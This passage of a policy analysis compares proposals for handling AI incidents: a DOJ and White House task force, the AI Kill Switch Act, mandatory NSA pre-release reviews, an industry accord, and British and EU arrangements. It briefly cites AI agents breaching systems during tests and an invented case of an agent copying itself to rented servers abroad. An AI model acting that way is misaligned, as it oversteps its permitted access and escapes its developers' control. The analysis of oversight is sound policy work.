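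The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force, which includes the FBI, will be the department's main contact for the Super Intelligence Force. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its purpose as preventing misuse of AI by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct". All of these involve a human culprit. The department has organised itself around the part of the problem closest to its existing work, as Graham Allison and James Q. Wilson would have expected.

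CISA is missing from the public plans, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the day after the announcement. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Those companies already deal with CISA, and many will never have dealt with the Director of National Intelligence. The omission is only partial, since the charter reportedly lists CISA's parent department among those to consult, and CISA helped write the October guidance on incidents. But CISA would probably be among the first to hear from a hospital or power company whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

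The Commission's complaint about the head of the CIA applies fairly well to Clayton, who has no control over the budgets or senior staff of CISA, NIST or the FTC. The Commission also thought that the CIA's head had too many jobs and usually neglected managing the other agencies. Clayton has to lead the intelligence agencies as well as the task force, and each of his vice chairs runs another organisation.

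John Koskinen managed the Year 2000 computer repairs with few formal powers, but he had a deadline for finishing them, while the Super Intelligence Force's deadline is for a report. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the group lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A president can also dissolve a task force more easily than an agency.

### A power to shut systems down: the AI Kill Switch Act

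The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security decide whether to shut down a private company's AI system, a decision that now belongs to no agency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report covered incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the bill would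 also make companies preserve forensic records. These records would help investigators after an incident.

The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill covers the system only if it also earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill might not cover a dangerous one unless officials treated it as a version of an older system.

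More seriously, the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and at least one of the models had not been released. The testing exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting each instance to the government. Removing the exclusion for tests that affect someone outside the company would still allow this and would close most of the gap.

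Security executives have raised practical objections. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." This objection is strong for copies that have spread beyond the developer's computers, like those in the invented case of the agent renting servers in five countries, but weaker for a large model that runs only in its developer's data centres.

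Gary Barlet of Illumio worried that businesses that depend on a model could lose it overnight. This happened to Anthropic's customers after the export order in June, so his concern is justified. The bill partly addresses it by letting officials slow a system before they stop it.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Brett Guthrie, a senior Republican, has supported the idea of a kill switch. If Congress does not pass the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will have more influence as the fourth-ranking House Democrat. In the Senate, an attempt to fast-track a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed in September.

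### Testing before release

A different approach is to find dangerous models before the public can use them. In a June 2026 order, President Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences.

The American AI Security Act would make such reviews compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would examine models before their first release and again after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations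 before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

This would give the government experience with a model before an emergency involving it, which it does not have now. Gottheimer argued that private testing organisations have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace such a review. The NSA has the clearances and much of the technical skill.

The bill is less suited to hostile action by an AI system. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model with those capabilities might never use them without instructions, while a model with modest ones might use them in an unexpected way. Many of the known breaches of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, some of them unreleased, so a review just before release would have come too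 late. The bill would not require the NSA to monitor the model afterwards.

The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. The kill switch bill is in a third committee, and a House bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence is in a fourth. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission warned that divided oversight in Congress could undo unity among the agencies, and the AI bills are already split among committees in a similar way.

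### Developer responsibility and the White House accord

In an October interview that MeriTalk reported, Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its developer, and said that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat".

This principle is hard to dispute morally, and it doesn't require finding a human attacker. Its legal basis is less certain, because the hacking statute requires intent and courts have barely begun to hear negligence claims over AI agents. The task force has also named no penalty, whereas a police officer can make an arrest.

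The administration's main instrument is the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September. It is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and announced some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
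|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This aim addresses the problem more directly than anything in the review bill, and the controls could cover models under test. If the companies keep to the dates, the accord will take effect before Congress is likely to pass legislation.

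But the companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, and they face no penalty for missing the published dates. AIG also had outside auditors and a board. An auditor can report that a company's controls are poor, but somebody else has to decide whether the company may keep running its agents.

State law may provide more pressure. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. As introduced, another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties of this kind. In November Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but no revised text had appeared by 26 November.

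### The British and European models

The British government names a lead department for each major risk on its national list. The department plans for the emergency, coordinates the national response and then usually leads the recovery or hands it to another department. The health department leads on pandemics, for instance, and the environment department on flooding. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates the departments. For AI, the obvious lead would be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models but cannot order a company to withdraw one.

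This practice settles in advance who must prepare, but it doesn't ensure that the department prepares for the right thing. The official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. It recommended abandoning lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole of society and giving the Cabinet Office the lead, because one department could not manage them. A large loss of control over an AI system might well be an emergency of that kind.

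The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report, including two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to fine these developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

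The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, a requirement the United States is still discussing. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, major property damage and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not near-misses. The reporting duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, which leaves some doubt about whether they cover models still being tested. As a regulator, the AI Office can demand documents and corrective measures, but it has no teams to disconnect servers in an emergency.

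### The proposals by function

In the table below, "yes" means a named body would have the job and the power to do it within the scheme's scope. "Partly" means the arrangement is voluntary, depends on what companies report, or covers only part of the function.

| Proposal | Warning | Detection | Decision | Action | Accounting | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Ordering a company to stop an agent |
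| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Tests, unreleased or smaller models, and copies the developer does not control |
| American AI Security Act | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Incidents before the review or after release |
| White House accord | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Companies that refuse to sign or comply |
| British lead departments | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Direct power over AI developers |
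| EU AI Act | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Stopping a system within hours |

The scores are judgements and the bills could change, but the American proposals complement one another more than they compete. The accord could make companies monitor their AI agents, Michael's system could pass their reports to the government, and the kill switch bill would let an official act on them. Even with all three in place, no agency would be responsible for containing an agent that its developer could not stop. No independent body would have to investigate afterwards, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes whether or not anyone committed a crime.

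### Whether one agency should own the whole threat

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would oversee the development of advanced AI and enforce safety rules, and development would pause until the department had staff and rules in place (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Neither bill had passed by December. The table omits the department because much would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

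Making one department responsible for AI threats would settle whose job they are, but it could create a new blind spot. A power regulator or an FBI field office may assume that the department is already handling anything unusual an AI agent does. If the department's analysts share a mistaken belief, there may be no other office able to correct them. The National Counterterrorism Center had less exclusive responsibility for terrorism, and in 2009 it still missed a suspect whom other agencies also failed to follow up.

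The second danger is concentrated power. The Commission admitted that its centre's most serious disadvantage was that it "may concentrate too much power in one place". An official who can switch off a company's main product could punish a critic or help a rival. The same official might also hesitate to act against a developer that supplies the army.

The Commission responded by proposing legal limits on the centre. Its head would need the Senate's approval and would testify to Congress, other agencies would keep command of their own people, and disputes would go to the President. The equivalent for AI would be to give one official authority over only the decision that no one is now responsible for making. Several agencies, the companies and their victims could keep watching for trouble, which would preserve most of the benefit of redundancy. An emergency order could lapse after a few days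 unless a court extended it, and investigators from outside the official's agency could examine each order afterwards.

This reply deals with concentrated power better than with the blind spot. When the functions are divided, one organisation has to pass a case to another, often with very little time, and the FAA never managed to do that with United 93 on 11 September 2001. The agencies watching for incidents would need to know which official to call and what evidence that official required, and to practise the call with a case in which no human attacker is ever found.
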